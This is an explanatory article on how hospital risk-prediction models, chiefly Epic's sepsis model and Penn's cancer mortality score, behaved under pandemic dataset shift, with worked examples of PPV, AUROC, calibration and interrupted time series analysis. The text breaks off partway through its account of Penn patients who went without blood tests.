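# How hospital prediction models failed during COVID-19, and what oversight can learn from it

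## How a hospital risk score works and what can break it

Hospital prediction models are computer programs that use a patient's electronic health record to estimate how likely the patient is to have a particular event within a set time. The event may be sepsis (a reaction to infection that damages the organs), a sudden decline that ends in intensive care, an admission from the emergency department, or death. The estimate is called a risk score, and hospitals use it to decide which patients a nurse or doctor should see first. Such models are common. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the American records company Epic Systems showing that, as of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of its sepsis model and more than 100 organisations still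 used the first.

In early 2020 hospitals filled with patients who had a disease that no model had been trained on. Hospitals also postponed much of their ordinary work. Some models raised far more alerts, some missed patients they would previously have flagged, and some performed much as before. At the University of Michigan, a committee switched off a sepsis model's alerts in April 2020. The explanation for these differences depends on the steps that turn a patient's record into an alert, and on what counts as a model "failing".

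### From the record to the bedside

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman is on a general medical ward with a fast pulse and a raised white cell count. Her nurse has entered her pulse, temperature, blood pressure and breathing rate, and the laboratory has filed her blood count. Nobody has measured her lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen.

A program collects these entries at a fixed interval, which is 15 minutes for Epic's sepsis model and an hour for CHARTwatch, an early warning system for general medicine patients at a Toronto hospital. *From compute to care*, an account of how the hospital deployed CHARTwatch, describes a script that gets the list of current patients and their demographics, laboratory results and vital signs, cleans the data, runs the model and puts each patient in a risk group.

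The model itself is a formula that its developers fitted to past patients whose outcomes they already knew. Epic's first version was a form of logistic regression, in which each input x has a weight b and the program adds up the products:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome. If the sum for the woman comes to −1.39, her odds are 1 to 4 and p is 20%. Epic's second version uses gradient-boosted trees, a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Both methods find correlations in past patients' data. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that a model of this kind works well while new patients resemble the old ones and may fail in another hospital or another period. The model's weights don't change unless someone refits it.

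A predicted risk of, say, 20% affects care only once the hospital attaches an action to it. The hospital sets an alert threshold, and the program flags every patient at or above it. CHARTwatch pages the ward doctors and the charge nurse about high-risk patients, shows every patient's risk group in the doctors' handover tool, and emails the charge nurses twice a day. Other systems show the risk without interrupting anyone. For example, CONCERN, an American early warning system, puts a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list.

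Choosing the threshold is a medical question. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) bases the choice on the harm of each kind of mistake. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true one, which makes sense if the benefit of acting on a true case is nine times the harm of acting on a false one. In the paper's example, surgery for ovarian tumours, clinicians from different countries put the right threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%. If the woman's ward has set its threshold at 10%, her score of 20% makes the nurse's phone ring.

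### One ward of 1,000 patients

Suppose the ward's model scores 1,000 patients once each, and 100 of them deteriorate within a day. The outcome prevalence, the share of all scored patients who have the outcome, is 10%. The model flags 80 of the 100 patients who deteriorate, so its sensitivity is 80%. It does not flag 810 of the 900 patients who stay stable, so its specificity is 90%. The other 90 stable patients trigger false alarms.

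Staff therefore received 170 alerts, of which 80 were right. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome, is 80/170, or 47%. The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

and with the ward's figures it gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 0.47.

All of these measures except prevalence depend on the threshold, but the AUROC does not. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the ward, 100 patients deteriorated and 900 did not, which gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs with one patient from each group. If the patient who deteriorated had the higher score in 81,000 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.90.

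The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which is a serious limitation. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged. The woman's score would drop from 20% to 0.2%, and with a threshold of 10%, the model would never trigger an alert. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency, catches this error. In a well-calibrated model, about one in five patients given a 20% risk should deteriorate. A model can rank patients well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse.

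Now the prevalence halves, so 50 patients deteriorate instead of 100, but the sick patients look as sick as before and the stable ones as stable. Sensitivity and specificity don't change. Neither does the AUROC, because it compares pairs of one sick and one stable patient, and typical patients in both groups look the same as before. The PPV falls to 30% because there are fewer sick patients to find and slightly more stable ones to set off false alarms.

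| Prevalence | Patients with the outcome | Correct alerts | False alarms | All alerts | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 240 | 67% | 0.90 |

A change in prevalence also makes the score poorly calibrated. If nothing else changes, a patient's true odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. For the woman, that is 1/4 × (1/19) / (1/9), which gives a true risk of just under 11%, while the screen still shows 20%. A patient right at the 10% threshold now has a true risk of 5%. By the arithmetic of Van Calster and colleagues, the ward now accepts nineteen false alarms per true one instead of nine, without anyone having decided to.

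Prevalence has the same effect in real hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four American health systems, setting the threshold at each so that sensitivity was 60%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUROC was 0.92 and the PPV was 20%. At Oregon Health & Science University, the model ranked patients less well, with an AUROC of 0.85, but its PPV was higher, at 26%. Sepsis was more than three times as common there (6.4% of hospital stays against 1.8%). If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given MetroHealth a PPV of about one half.

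A PPV also depends on the unit and time window used to calculate it. The Oregon figure of 26% is the share of hospital stays with an alert in which the patient developed sepsis at any time after the first alert. When Wong and colleagues instead counted each 15-minute score as a case and checked whether sepsis began within four hours, the PPV at the same hospital was 2%. Two papers can therefore report very different PPVs for the same model and both be correct.

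### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) has changed, where X is the inputs and Y is the outcome.

**A change in the inputs, P(X),** means that the mix of patients changes, but a patient with given inputs runs the same risk as before. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, a study of surgical patients in Munich, found fewer planned operations in the first wave and patients with worse ASA scores, which anaesthetists use to grade general fitness before surgery. If patients with a given score having a given operation still die as often as before, a model that correctly estimated the risk for each type of patient remains correct. Its AUROC may still fall, because patients who are all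 gravely ill are harder to rank by risk than a mixture of ill and healthy patients.

The **outcome frequency, P(Y)**, can change while patients who have the outcome look as they did before. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a model built in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and moved to one where 20% do. The model will underestimate the risk in the new hospital. The invented ward, where prevalence halved, is an example of the same shift in the other direction.

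**The relation between the inputs and the outcome, P(Y|X), can change**, so that the same inputs go with a different risk. Before 2020, a fever on the ward was decent evidence of a bacterial infection, but then COVID-19 began to cause a large share of fevers. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the Michigan committee, write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the shift at Michigan "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis".

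The categories overlap more than the notation suggests. On the invented ward, only the prevalence changed, but the woman's true risk fell from 20% to 11% for the same inputs, so P(Y|X) changed too. The textbook definitions distinguish the cases by what stays fixed, which is P(Y|X) when the inputs shift and P(X|Y) when the outcome frequency shifts, but in hospitals these seldom stay fixed. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, write that several changes at once are "more common than not" in health care.

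They also argue that a hospital cannot work out what to repair from the statistics alone. In their example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the inputs are distributed differently. The second hospital uses different monitoring equipment, which produces different numbers for the same patient, so someone has to recalibrate the measurements. Reweighting the training data to resemble the new patients, the obvious correction, does not help. If only the prevalence has changed, the hospital can simply adjust the predicted probabilities, but if a fever now means something different, it may need a new model.

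The pandemic changed at least four things in hospitals, and they do not correspond exactly to the notation. It changed which patients came, as in Munich. It also changed what staff measured and recorded. The Munich anaesthetists began to record the ASA score more often and continued to do so afterwards. The standard list of diagnosis codes had no entry for COVID-19 until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome, as Butler and colleagues recount. Treatment changed too, because doctors had no established therapy for the disease in March 2020 and acquired some over the following year. Each effective treatment weakens the link between being very ill on admission and dying. Finally, the pandemic changed how often the outcome occurred. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that more than a quarter of patients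 hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

Each documented case involves a different mix of these four. The admission model that Feng and colleagues cite relies on breathing rate and on how patients arrive at the emergency department, so it is vulnerable to different changes than a model that relies on past diagnoses.

### A test that nobody ordered

A missing test result is itself information, because doctors order tests when they are worried. The woman on the ward has no lactate result, probably because nobody thought she needed one.

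In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied how 272 common laboratory tests related to three-year survival among 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, simply having the test ordered was associated with survival, regardless of the result. An order usually went with a higher risk of death, but for 22 tests, including some typical of routine check-ups, it went with a lower one. For 118 of the 174 tests where they made the comparison, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

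Agniel and colleagues' clearest example is the white cell count. Three-year survival was 85.4% for patients with a normal count at 4 am, compared with 91.4% for those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm and 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. They explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

Model builders use this signal, sometimes deliberately. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean ward score that replaces a missing laboratory value with the patient's last result or, if there is none, a normal value. The score has to fill many gaps, since 98.7% of the 24,359 hospital stays in the study had no lactate result. Patients who deteriorated had fewer gaps than patients who did not, and the model reached an AUROC of 0.86 with the available data. Several of the authors work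 for the company that makes the score, but the reasoning does not depend on them, because a missing test usually does mean that the doctor was not worried.

A test order stops being a sign of a clinician's concern when the reason for testing changes. Suppose a hospital adds lactate to the standard orders for everyone who arrives with a cough. A model that counts the presence of the test as a warning sign will then score patients too high. Finlayson and colleagues warn of this in the supplement to their letter. The Korean score would also change, since some of the extra tests would come back abnormal in patients for whom it had previously assumed normal values. The opposite error arises when staff short of time skip a blood draw they would otherwise have done. The program fills in a normal value, and a sick patient gets too low a score.

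Some models are designed to wait for key data before their scores are used. Epic advises against relying on the second version of its sepsis model in a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues discarded first-hour scores calculated without one. As a result, between 9.8% and 30.1% of patients with sepsis, depending on the health system, met the criteria for it before the model had produced a usable score.

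### Alerts, accuracy and harm

A claim that a model "failed" during the pandemic may mean that the number of alerts changed, that the predictions became less accurate, or that patients came to harm. Researchers often conflate these findings, though each needs its own evidence.

The number of alerts is the easiest measure to obtain, because the hospital's computers log every message, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. In the table's example, if the prevalence doubles from 10% to 20%, alerts rise from 170 to 240. The nurses may well complain, but the model ranks patients as well as before and a larger share of its alerts are right. If the prevalence instead halves to 5%, alerts drop to 135 but the PPV gets worse. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward that lacks the staff to answer them. Refitting the model might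 not fix this kind of over-alerting.

Measuring a model's accuracy requires knowing patients' outcomes, which come later and are often open to dispute. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the record showed signs of organ damage, a culture of blood or another body fluid, and at least two doses of antibiotics. This excluded patients whose sepsis went untreated. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then count as evidence of sepsis, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the model look better than it was. They were somewhat reassured that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version went live.

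Harm is the hardest of the three to establish. A missed or correct alert may make no difference to a patient if the nurse has already called the doctor or treatment has begun. To measure a model's effect on patients, researchers have to compare patients whose staff see the score with similar patients whose staff do not. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for CONCERN, which estimates risk from the pattern of nurses' record-keeping. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units to see the coloured icon or to go without it. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 35.6% lower in the units with the icon, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more frequent. The model's AUROC could not have predicted these results. Wong and colleagues studied far more patients,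 but they state that they did not design their study to measure any effect on deaths.

Hospitals have mostly relied on weaker evidence than this. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, observe that the upkeep of clinical models has long depended on complaints from users. Complaints are a good way to find models that alert too often, but not models that flag too few patients, because users get no alert to complain about when a model misses someone.

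## Sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals and the pause at Michigan

The model that Michigan switched off in April 2020 was the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018. Epic had fitted it to more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems, none of them Michigan's. The score runs from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, the physician who chaired Michigan's committee on clinical AI, explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that it is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. On Michigan's wards, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. The hospital's operations committee had chosen this threshold, which was within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

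### A weak model before the pandemic

Singh and his colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 Michigan patients between December 2018 and October 2019, before COVID-19. They published the results in June 2021, fourteen months after the pause. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

The model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of them, a positive predictive value of 12%. Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have to evaluate eight people to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33%.

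The scores were also too high. If a score of 6 meant a 6% risk, sepsis should have followed within six hours of at least 6% of scores at or above the threshold. Healthcare Innovation, a trade magazine, reports the study's finding that staff who rechecked patients at every such score would have evaluated 109 patients for each one who developed sepsis within four hours. That is less than 1%, and counting two more hours could hardly raise it to 6%.

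The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the patients it missed, 60% received antibiotics in time anyway. It flagged only 183 patients whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Singh traces the difference to how Epic defined its outcome. The company counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and it dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model fitted to that outcome predicts when doctors will recognise sepsis, partly from information they already have. Singh thought Epic had answered a question of little use to a hospital, though he did not think its analysis was mistaken.

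Epic disputed the study. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the 183 patients were exactly the ones the model was meant for, that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital does before going live, and that their threshold flagged too many patients. The complaint about the threshold is partly fair when applied to the number of false alarms, but Michigan used the same threshold, 6, in practice, and the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Two years later another study, on data from 2019 and 2020, found that the alerts came late. This time Epic said in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review that the threshold was several points higher than most of its customers used.

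In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined timing further, using 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time excluding more of the late scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

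| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model therefore ranked patients no better than chance when a warning would have told staff something new. Kamran and colleagues suspect that one cause was the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Early prediction is also harder for any model, because the record contains less data. To separate the two causes, they built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Based on that comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop came from predicting earlier, and the rest from its dependence on what clinicians had already done.

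Evidence from emergency departments is more favourable. MetroHealth in Cleveland ran a randomised trial in which doctors and pharmacists received the model's warnings for some emergency patients. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director says the workflow was so effective that the hospital ended the trial early and turned the warnings on for everyone. The director gives much of the credit to the team that responded to the warnings. A model that ranks patients poorly on the wards may still be useful in the emergency department if staff have time to act on its warnings, which few nurses had in April 2020.

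### The pause

Nurses were the first to notice the problem, and Singh recalls that they reported sepsis alerts "at levels that felt untenable". The hospital's existing committee on clinical AI, which Singh led, stopped the alerts between three and four weeks after Michigan's first COVID-19 patient entered hospital.

The Michigan committee could not refit the model to the new patients because the first version has fixed weights. It could either turn the alerts off or raise the threshold, which would have cut the number of alerts but also lowered the model's already poor sensitivity.

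"Decommission", the word Finlayson and colleagues use for the committee's decision, is too strong, because the model kept calculating scores and the alerts later returned. Kamran and colleagues had scores for adult hospital stays through December 2020. When the 24-hospital study was published in November 2021, Singh said the hospital "uses" a threshold of 6 on its wards. Wong and colleagues confirm that the first version triggered live alerts at Michigan until the second replaced it, shortly before their data collection began there in November 2024. None of these accounts includes the date the alerts returned or any information on whether the committee retested the model first.

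### Counting the alerts

Nobody had measured the increase when the nurses complained. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* did so a year and a half later, and Singh says the nurses' reports were the main reason for the study. It covers hospitals in four health systems: the University of Michigan, NYU Langone in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St Louis. The researchers took the scores from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020 and counted an alert at every hospital when a score reached 6, with no more than one alert per patient per day. They then aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case, so day 0 is a different calendar date in different places.

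| Week starting, in days from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The study mainly compares the week starting 21 days before the first case with the week starting 21 days after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, the number of alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. The average number of alerts per hospital rose from 40 to 57 a day, but the alerts were not spread evenly. The share of patients with an alert rose at most of the larger hospitals, while it rose at some smaller ones and fell at others.

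The total number of alerts hardly changed for the first two weeks, then jumped from 1,042 to 1,363 in the fourth week, when Michigan paused its alerts. If Michigan's own numbers followed the same pattern, the nurses' complaints led to the pause within days of the steepest rise.

The doubling of the share overstates the increase in alerts, because part of it comes from hospitals having fewer patients. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share would still have risen from 9.4% to 14.4%. The increase to 1,363 alerts raised it to 20.5%. About 5 of the 11 percentage points therefore come from the drop in patients and 6 from additional alerts.

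The split depends on which change is counted first. Counting the extra alerts first attributes 4 percentage points of the rise to them and 7 to the drop in patients. The order doesn't matter if the two effects are multiplied. The share grew by a factor of 2.19, which is 1.43 for the extra alerts times 1.53 for the drop in patients. By any of these calculations, each cause accounts for roughly half of the rise.

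All of them assume that the patients who stayed away would not have triggered alerts. That is plausible for people due for a planned knee operation, but it can't be exactly right. The opposite extreme is to assume that the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered alerts as often as everyone else. Their absence would then have removed 331 alerts, leaving 622, and the share would have stayed at 9.4%. The whole rise in the share would come from new alerts, and the patients who remained or newly arrived would have produced 741 additional alerts rather than 410.

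The weekly figures tend to support the milder assumption. Between the week of the first case and the week after it, the number of patients fell by 1,237, but the number of alerts fell by only 10. An average group of 1,237 patients would have produced 116 alerts. However, COVID-19 patients were already arriving in that second week, and their alerts may have offset a larger drop.

### Sicker patients or a broken link

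Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan alerts "spurious" and blame a change in the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Epic had fitted the model's weights before the virus appeared, so a viral fever raised the score as much as a bacterial one. They also mention changes in patients' demographic characteristics, a different kind of shift that affects the model's inputs. They give no count of true and false alerts in their letter.

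*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers a more ordinary explanation for the higher share. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a model that gives sick patients high scores is working as it should. Singh is an author of both papers and put forward both explanations when the study came out.

Cancelled surgeries can explain why a higher share of patients triggered alerts, but not why the total number of alerts rose, since sending healthy people home doesn't create alerts. The disagreement is about whether the newly admitted or sicker patients who triggered the extra alerts were as likely to develop sepsis as the model predicted.

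A third possibility is that doctors gave COVID-19 patients antibiotics as a precaution, before anyone could rule out a bacterial infection. Because the model uses antibiotics as an input, these prescriptions would have raised the scores even if patients were no sicker and fever was still as reliable a sign of sepsis as before.

The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether the model got worse or simply had more sick people to score. A test would compare the proportion of patients with similar scores, say from 6 to 8, who developed bacterial sepsis before and after the first COVID-19 case. If the proportion held steady, the model was as good as before. If it fell, the same score had come to mean a lower risk, as Finlayson and colleagues believe. Comparing patients with and without COVID-19 separately would show whether the new disease was responsible. Breaking each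 score into its inputs would show how much temperature and antibiotics each contributed.

The definition of sepsis would matter a great deal in such a study. The criteria Wong and colleagues used require a culture, but it doesn't have to grow anything. A patient on a ventilator with COVID-19 whose doctor takes cultures and starts antibiotics as a precaution would count as a case of sepsis, and the alert would look correct even with no bacteria to treat. Testing the claim about bacterial sepsis therefore requires culture results.

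Kamran and colleagues cite a study of nine hospitals which found that the model separated septic from non-septic patients about as well among people with COVID-19 as among people without it, despite a large difference in alerts. This is evidence against a complete failure of the model, but it doesn't rule out false alarms. If a viral fever added three points to every COVID-19 patient's score, the patients' order and the AUROC among them would stay the same, but everyone who would otherwise have scored 3, 4 or 5 would now set off an alert. Both this kind of error and a real increase in patients' risk could produce many more alerts with similar ranking.

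The pause was reasonable under either explanation. According to the 24-hospital study, many hospitals had built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, so even an accurate alert could lead a nurse to respond in the wrong way. Pausing the alerts probably did little harm. In the earlier Michigan validation, the model flagged 183 septic patients whom doctors had not treated in time, or about four a week. That was in an ordinary year, though, and overstretched doctors may have missed more. The accounts of the pause do not include a count of septic patients treated late while the alerts were off.

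### The model since 2020

The nine-hospital study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses or cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other conditions. If the same pattern holds for a single hospital over time, the model would have done worse during the first wave, which made every hospital more like the ones where it performs worst.

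Epic began work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in 2022. The new version defined sepsis by the clinical criteria researchers use instead of by billing codes, and it let each hospital train the model on its own patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on the same patients at four health systems. Across sites, the AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. At 60% sensitivity, the PPV was 7% to 14% for the old version and 13% to 26% for the new one.

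The objection about timing also applies less to the new version. When Wong and colleagues discarded every score that came after a clinician's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Michigan, where the PPV was 13%, correct alerts came a median of seven hours before that first order. In the same study, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to reach 60% sensitivity, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so hospitals cannot copy each other's settings.

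Mass General Brigham, one of the four systems in the alert study, tested the new version before showing it to anyone. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023 and ran it silently on 198,494 more between March and August 2024. For the same model and patients, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Anyone comparing a model's accuracy at a hospital before and after a crisis would have to use the same definition both times, or risk mistaking a change of definition for model drift.

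The AUROC of 0.89 covers all patients, two thirds of whom visited the emergency department and went home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 by the same definition. When a pandemic keeps people with minor injuries away, that alone can lower the AUROC substantially.

Dutta and colleagues checked the model's accuracy each week and found no drift. But their study lasted less than six months and included no upheaval comparable to the spring of 2020, and the model was trained on data from patients admitted when COVID-19 was already a familiar diagnosis. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would perform if another new disease emerged.

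False alarms remain common. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, Dutta and colleagues found a PPV of 11%, or about nine patients to evaluate for each case. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) argue that even such figures overstate performance, because researchers usually judge a model by each patient's highest score. They studied 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, using the new version as Epic ships it, without local training. By the usual method, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead judged it hour by hour, on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

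The usual evaluation method favours the model. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score from the hours just before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. Most patients without sepsis go home within hours, so they have little time to set off an alert. Nurses on a ward, however, have to respond to alerts before anyone knows how a patient's stay will end.

Hospitals often try to reduce the burden of alerts by silencing them for some hours after a patient's first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been correct. The 24-hospital study also had a limit of one alert per patient per day, so its 43% figure is the increase in patients flagged each day. Nurses at a hospital without such a limit could have seen a quite different increase in messages.

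In May 2025, 125 organisations were still running the old version and 78 were running the new one, according to figures Epic gave Dutta and colleagues.

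## A cancer mortality score that flagged too few patients at Penn

Nurses at Michigan complained because their model sent too many alerts. At the University of Pennsylvania Health System (Penn), a model for cancer outpatients flagged fewer people in 2020 than before, and none of the accounts of the case mentions a complaint. The model estimates the probability that a patient will die within 180 days. Since January 2019, Penn has used it to identify patients whose risk is 10% or more and prompt their oncologists to talk with them about what they want from treatment and at the end of their lives.

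### What goes into the score

Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019) built the model from the records of 26,525 patients at 11 Penn clinics (*Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*). Of these patients, 4.0% died within 180 days of a visit. Like the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the model uses gradient-boosted trees. Its 559 inputs include age and sex, counts of diagnosis codes, and laboratory results from the 180 days before the visit. For each common laboratory test, it uses the lowest, highest, first and last results, how much they varied and how many there were.

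Of the ten inputs that the trees used most often, seven came from blood tests and three were counts of cancer diagnoses. The most used was the latest level of albumin, a blood protein that tends to fall in serious illness.

The model had an AUROC of 0.87 on patients held back from training. At a high threshold that flagged only 2% of patients, 49% of those flagged died within 180 days, but these deaths were only about a quarter of all deaths. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a later test on live predictions, in which the AUROC was 0.89 overall and between 0.74 and 0.96 for individual cancers.

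Penn chose a much lower threshold, 10%, for everyday use. Before the pandemic, 35.0% of visits reached it, but only 7.4% of visits came within 180 days of the patient's death, so at most about one flag in five was followed by death in that period. That is tolerable if an unneeded conversation does little harm and a needed one does a lot of good. Penn Medicine reports that in a randomised trial the prompts quadrupled the rate of such conversations and reduced the use of aggressive chemotherapy near the end of life. A missed flag can therefore harm a patient even though no treatment could have prevented the death.

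### Fewer flags from June 2020

Parikh and colleagues examined 237,336 visits by 34,666 patients to 18 Penn clinics in 2019 and 2020. They compared the months before the pandemic with March to May 2020, when stay-at-home orders first took effect, and with the rest of that year.

| | Jan 2019 – Feb 2020 | Mar – May 2020 | Jun – Dec 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 141,969 | 27,582 | 67,785 |
| Visits flagged as high-risk | 35.0% | not given | 28.2% |
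| Mean predicted risk | 13.2% | 12% | 11.0% |
| Deaths within 180 days | 7.4% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Sensitivity | 58.8% | not given | 42.3% |
| Visits with no recent blood test | 17.7% | 19.8% | 24.1% |
| Visits by telemedicine | 0.01% | 20.0% | 26.4% |

The patients' age, race, insurance, number of other illnesses and average laboratory values barely changed. Parikh and colleagues conclude that similar patients were getting lower scores.

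To separate the effect of the pandemic from older trends, they used an interrupted time series. This method fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃PT

Y is the share of visits flagged in a month, T is the number of months since the study began, and P is 0 before the pandemic and 1 from June 2020. The term β₂ is the jump from one line to the other, and β₃ is the change in slope. The researchers left March to May 2020 out of both lines because patients and clinics were still changing their habits.

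At the jump, the share of flagged visits fell by 6.7 percentage points. It had already been falling by 0.26 points a month before the pandemic, and from June it rose by 0.83 points a month. The second line therefore gains 1.09 points a month on the old trend and reaches it after about six months, in December 2020. The old trend also accounts for some of the 6.8-point difference between the averages in the table. The midpoints of the two periods are more than 13 months apart, so the trend alone, had it continued, would have lowered the share by about 3.5 points.

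The fall in mean predicted risk, from 13.2% to 11.0%, is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. It was a drop of about a sixth, but the death rate also fell by about a seventh, so a model that worked as well as before would have produced lower scores too. Parikh and colleagues, however, describe mortality as similar across the periods and warn that they may have missed some deaths in late 2020. If they did, the death rate fell by less than a seventh, and the scores fell further than they should have.

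### Patients without blood tests

A man with bowel cancer might have had a blood test every few weeks until March 2020, when he began avoiding the hospital and his oncologist started phoning him instead. In June, his record would still contain results from January and February, so his score would change little. By September, those results would be more than 180 days old, and the program would have no recent blood tests to use.

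When they built the model, Parikh and colleagues replaced each missing laboratory value with the median for all patients and each missing count with zero. If the live program does the same, it assigns the man a typical albumin level and no sign of frequent testing. His cancer diagnosis still raises his score, but probably not to the 10% threshold. From June to December 2020, the average score was 1.5% for visits without a recent blood test and 14.0% for visits with one. Half of the scores without a test were between 1.2% and 1.4%, so hardly any of these patients could reach the threshold.

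The six-month window would also explain why the share of visits without a recent test was higher in the second half of 2020 than during the first lockdown. A patient who stopped having tests in March still had results within the window until September.

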